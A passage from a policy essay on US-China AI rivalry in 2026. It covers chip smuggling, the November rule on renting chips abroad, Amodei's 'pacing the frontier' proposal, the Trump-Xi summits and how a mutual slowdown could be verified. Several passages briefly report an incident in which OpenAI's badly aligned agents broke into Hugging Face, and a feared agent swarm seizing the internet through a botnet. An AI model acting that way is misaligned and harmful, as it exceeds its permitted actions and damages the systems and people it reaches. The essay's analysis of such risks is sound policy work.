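Some chips reach China without a licence. On the same day in December 2025 that Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, the Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

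A court case proves that smuggling happens but not how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Smuggling is a minor problem if the low figure is right, but it supplies some of China's best laboratories if the high one is. The middle figure would be 14 times the number of chips High-Flyer had bought by 2022, though smugglers' customers probably can't assemble them all into a few large data centres, as training the biggest models requires.

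Nvidia long played down smuggling. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He also said the company had complied with the export controls.

Smuggling doesn't show that the controls are useless, since a smuggled chip costs more, comes without the maker's support and may never arrive. But every chip that gets through weakens the controls without giving the United States the revenue or influence that open sales are meant to bring. More inspectors and better chip tracking therefore make sense for anyone who wants any controls, including Sacks's milder version.

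### The rule on renting chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's newest chips could rent them in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. The export rules mostly covered where chips went, not who used them over the internet. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a new rule, it said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way.

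The rule took effect on 19 November. As Morrison Foerster explains it, a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre with these features:

1. The data centre provides computing to companies that have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
2. The computing it provides to them exceeds a TPP of 12 million in total.
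3. The total includes any other data centres linked to it so that they work as one.

The limit equals only about 760 H200s, or roughly 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer had in 2022 would be about four times the limit. A data centre just below it could still repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in about five months, but the best models of 2026 need far more computing power. A Chinese start-up can therefore keep renting enough chips to serve its customers, but a laboratory that wants to train a frontier model abroad needs a licence.

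The rule also covers changes of use, so a company that buys chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory needs a licence for the rental. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that the chips will be diverted. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. Other provisions make it harder for a chip designer to disguise AI chips as something else in order to have a foreign factory produce them.

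Its weak point is the word "knows", because a Chinese laboratory could rent through a company registered elsewhere, and a data centre owner who is paid well has little reason to ask who is behind the company. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about past rentals "contestable". The public can comment until January, so the details may change.

Even so, this is one of the more promising chip rules, because it closes a gap that made the others easier to evade. It will also help show whether the controls work. If Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on rented chips, their models should fall further behind in 2027 and 2028. If they don't, renting mattered less than American officials thought, or the laboratories have found another way around the controls.

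According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. Bessent had said that he and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed on chip restrictions, though AsiaOne reports that he later played down the differences. Wanting to beat China didn't produce agreement about chips even within the cabinet.

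### Theft, research and electricity

Protecting laboratories does best on the three questions. The theft of a model can wipe out months of a lead in a day, criminals would also want the model, and tighter security makes accidents and misuse less likely too. The government also has good reason to be involved. A company has reason to protect its model's weights because losing them would reduce its sales, but it has no reason to pay for protecting the country's lead, which would also shrink. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign spies that a company's security staff can't find out.

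The main danger is driving away Chinese-born researchers. Distillation is also hard to stop, because a customer who asks a model a million questions may be copying it or may simply use it heavily.

The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's requirement for a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. This won't help thieves much, because they would have ignored the requirement. But it leaves companies freer to keep copies of their best models in foreign data centres, which may be easier to break into.

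The case for public research funding is much the same as it was after Sputnik, but research is a weak way to beat China because scientists publish their results and Chinese scientists read them. Officials therefore have reason to stop promoting research as a way to beat China, though not to cut its funding. A programme promoted that way may lose its money when alarm about China fades.

Electricity is different because a power station can't leak. China's clearest advantage is in energy, and American data centres compete for power with homes and factories. New power lines and faster grid connections would help AI developers and everyone else. But companies planning to spend up to $740 billion in a year can pay for their own power plants, so public money does more good when spent on transmission lines, which serve many users and cross several states.

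### "If we slow down, China will not"

In September 2026 the industry itself proposed slowing down, which challenged the race argument more than any state law had. The proposal came from Amodei, who had long wanted to stay ahead of China. In January, according to Semafor, he had written that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

By September, Amodei had decided that AI development was moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents would do. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds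 of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading laboratory gives outside testers, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its promises and watch how it trains its models, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Laboratories in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support. Competition law, for example, generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.
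3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei wanted AI labs to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

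Several of his competitors backed him. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters, and reports that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated that they agreed. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal.

Trump refused at once, telling reporters in Ireland that "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that some regulation was needed, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but gave no specifics. On 14 September he phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience over speakerphone that Amodei's warning was a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, although Amodei hadn't proposed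 one.

Sacks made an objection that didn't depend on China. He said Amodei wanted rules that would protect established companies from newer ones, and told laboratories that were frightened of their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. Unlike Sacks, Karpf (2026) wants more regulation, but he also distrusted Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both are right that Anthropic has a commercial interest, but that doesn't remove the danger, which OpenAI's own agents had demonstrated two months earlier.

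### How Beijing heard it

In China, the plan looked like containment. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes experts who thought the laboratories and the White House both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that no company would really slow down, and described the companies almost exactly as American officials describe China: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

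The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder. He criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for AI that is open and good for all. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, though Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, took his remarks as a rejection. She quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who said that China didn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

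Along with a slowdown in AI development, Amodei urged Washington to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from distilling American models. He thinks the slowdown and the restrictions belong together because a secure lead lets American laboratories take their time, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a Chinese official could easily read the proposal as asking China to slow down and also have fewer chips.

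The dispute therefore didn't really test whether China would slow down if America did, because no government offered Beijing a deal in which both would give something up. It did show that China won't slow down at an American company's request, and that Trump treated the prediction that "China will not" as a fact and was unwilling to find out more.

Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a law, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They cover risk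 assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general.

The six-week wait is a meaningful sacrifice because it takes up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, though other American laboratories can use the time to overtake Anthropic. The law Amodei wants would make the wait 60 to 90 days. If the lead is seven months, a 90-day wait would reduce it substantially, but American researchers would still be working with AI about four months ahead of the best that Chinese laboratories had built for themselves.

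### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. The White House described the 24 September summit in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. The countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another session by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

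*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel is useful only if the governments use it, and after the Hugging Face incident, Washington might well have had to make the first call.

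Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. The pledge goes further than the one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer because nobody has defined "major". Neither side has explained how the new pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

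Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". At the same gathering, Xi called for joint work on AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two men left their disputes over chips unresolved. The American rule on renting chips took effect that same day.

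The two summits produced talks, a hotline and a military pledge, but no limit on building AI. They show that rivals can still reach agreements. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and said in the same interview that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

### What a mutual slowdown would need

A slowdown by both countries would need a way to check compliance, a benefit for each side, and a response to cheating. The literature on checking compliance is mostly academic. In October 2026 a blogger, josefely (2026), tried to bring it to a wider public in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* The essay assumes that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, and its scenario for a joint slowdown begins after a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to change minds.

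**Verification** is easiest for the largest sites. A hundred thousand H200s use about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city, and a building with that much power supply is visible from space. The 760 H200s in the American rental rule would fit in one ordinary building. A treaty could therefore limit giant training runs far more reliably than small experiments, and it would do almost nothing to limit better training methods, which may come from small experiments. Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers. Inspectors would have to see its records to find out, or the chips would have to keep a log that nobody could alter.

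Inspections make theft harder to prevent, because an inspector who can see how a laboratory trains its models can also learn its secrets. The US government might accept METR as an inspector of American laboratories, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust an American non-profit. Smuggled chips also make inspection harder, because they don't appear in official records.

How good the checking has to be depends on how fast a cheat could gain. Suppose America is seven months ahead, both countries agree to a slower pace, and China secretly carries on at full speed:

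| Agreed pace | Ground China gains each month | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | One week | 28 months |
| Half of normal | Two weeks | 14 months |
| A complete halt | One month | 7 months |

If American inspectors needed four months to discover cheating on a half-speed agreement, the lead would shrink from seven months to five. That loss would be unpleasant but not disastrous, so the United States could accept imperfect checks on a modest slowdown, though not on a halt. This estimate probably overstates the loss in one way, because Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to distil, but it understates the loss if a cheater could use AI to speed up its own research.

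China has no such lead to protect it. If the United States cheated on the half-speed agreement for a year, China would go from seven months behind to 13. Its leaders would need better checks than the Americans do, and those checks would have to cover unreleased models in San Francisco, which they can't download and test. An American proposal that addresses only Chinese cheating will look as one-sided in Beijing as Amodei's essay did.

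A general slowdown is harder to make worthwhile for both countries than a narrower agreement. America would gain time to make its models safe while still ahead, but China would be agreeing to stay behind. China would probably want something in return, most obviously chips, and giving up chip controls would make the American lead less secure. Smaller agreements avoid this trade. In an interview about his essay, Amodei called a promise not to develop biological weapons with AI the bare minimum. Chen thought the two governments might discuss keeping AI models away from people who attack banks and power grids, which wouldn't require either country to give up any progress.

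Even these talks are at an early stage. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries hadn't yet agreed on which models to test or how to test them.

**A response to cheating** has to be ready before anyone cheats. The simplest is for the other side to resume development at full speed, but this threat is credible only if its laboratories have kept their staff and computers. Washington could also cancel licences for chip sales and rentals, and Beijing could withhold rare earths, which American industry needs. Milder steps would have to come first, because a government whose only option is to end the agreement will hesitate to accuse anyone. Some violations would be accidents. OpenAI's staff didn't intend their agents to attack Hugging Face, and a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a training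 run in the same way. The two governments would therefore need to be able to ask each other what had happened. The channel they agreed on in September would be a good way to do this, once they have decided what counts as an incident.
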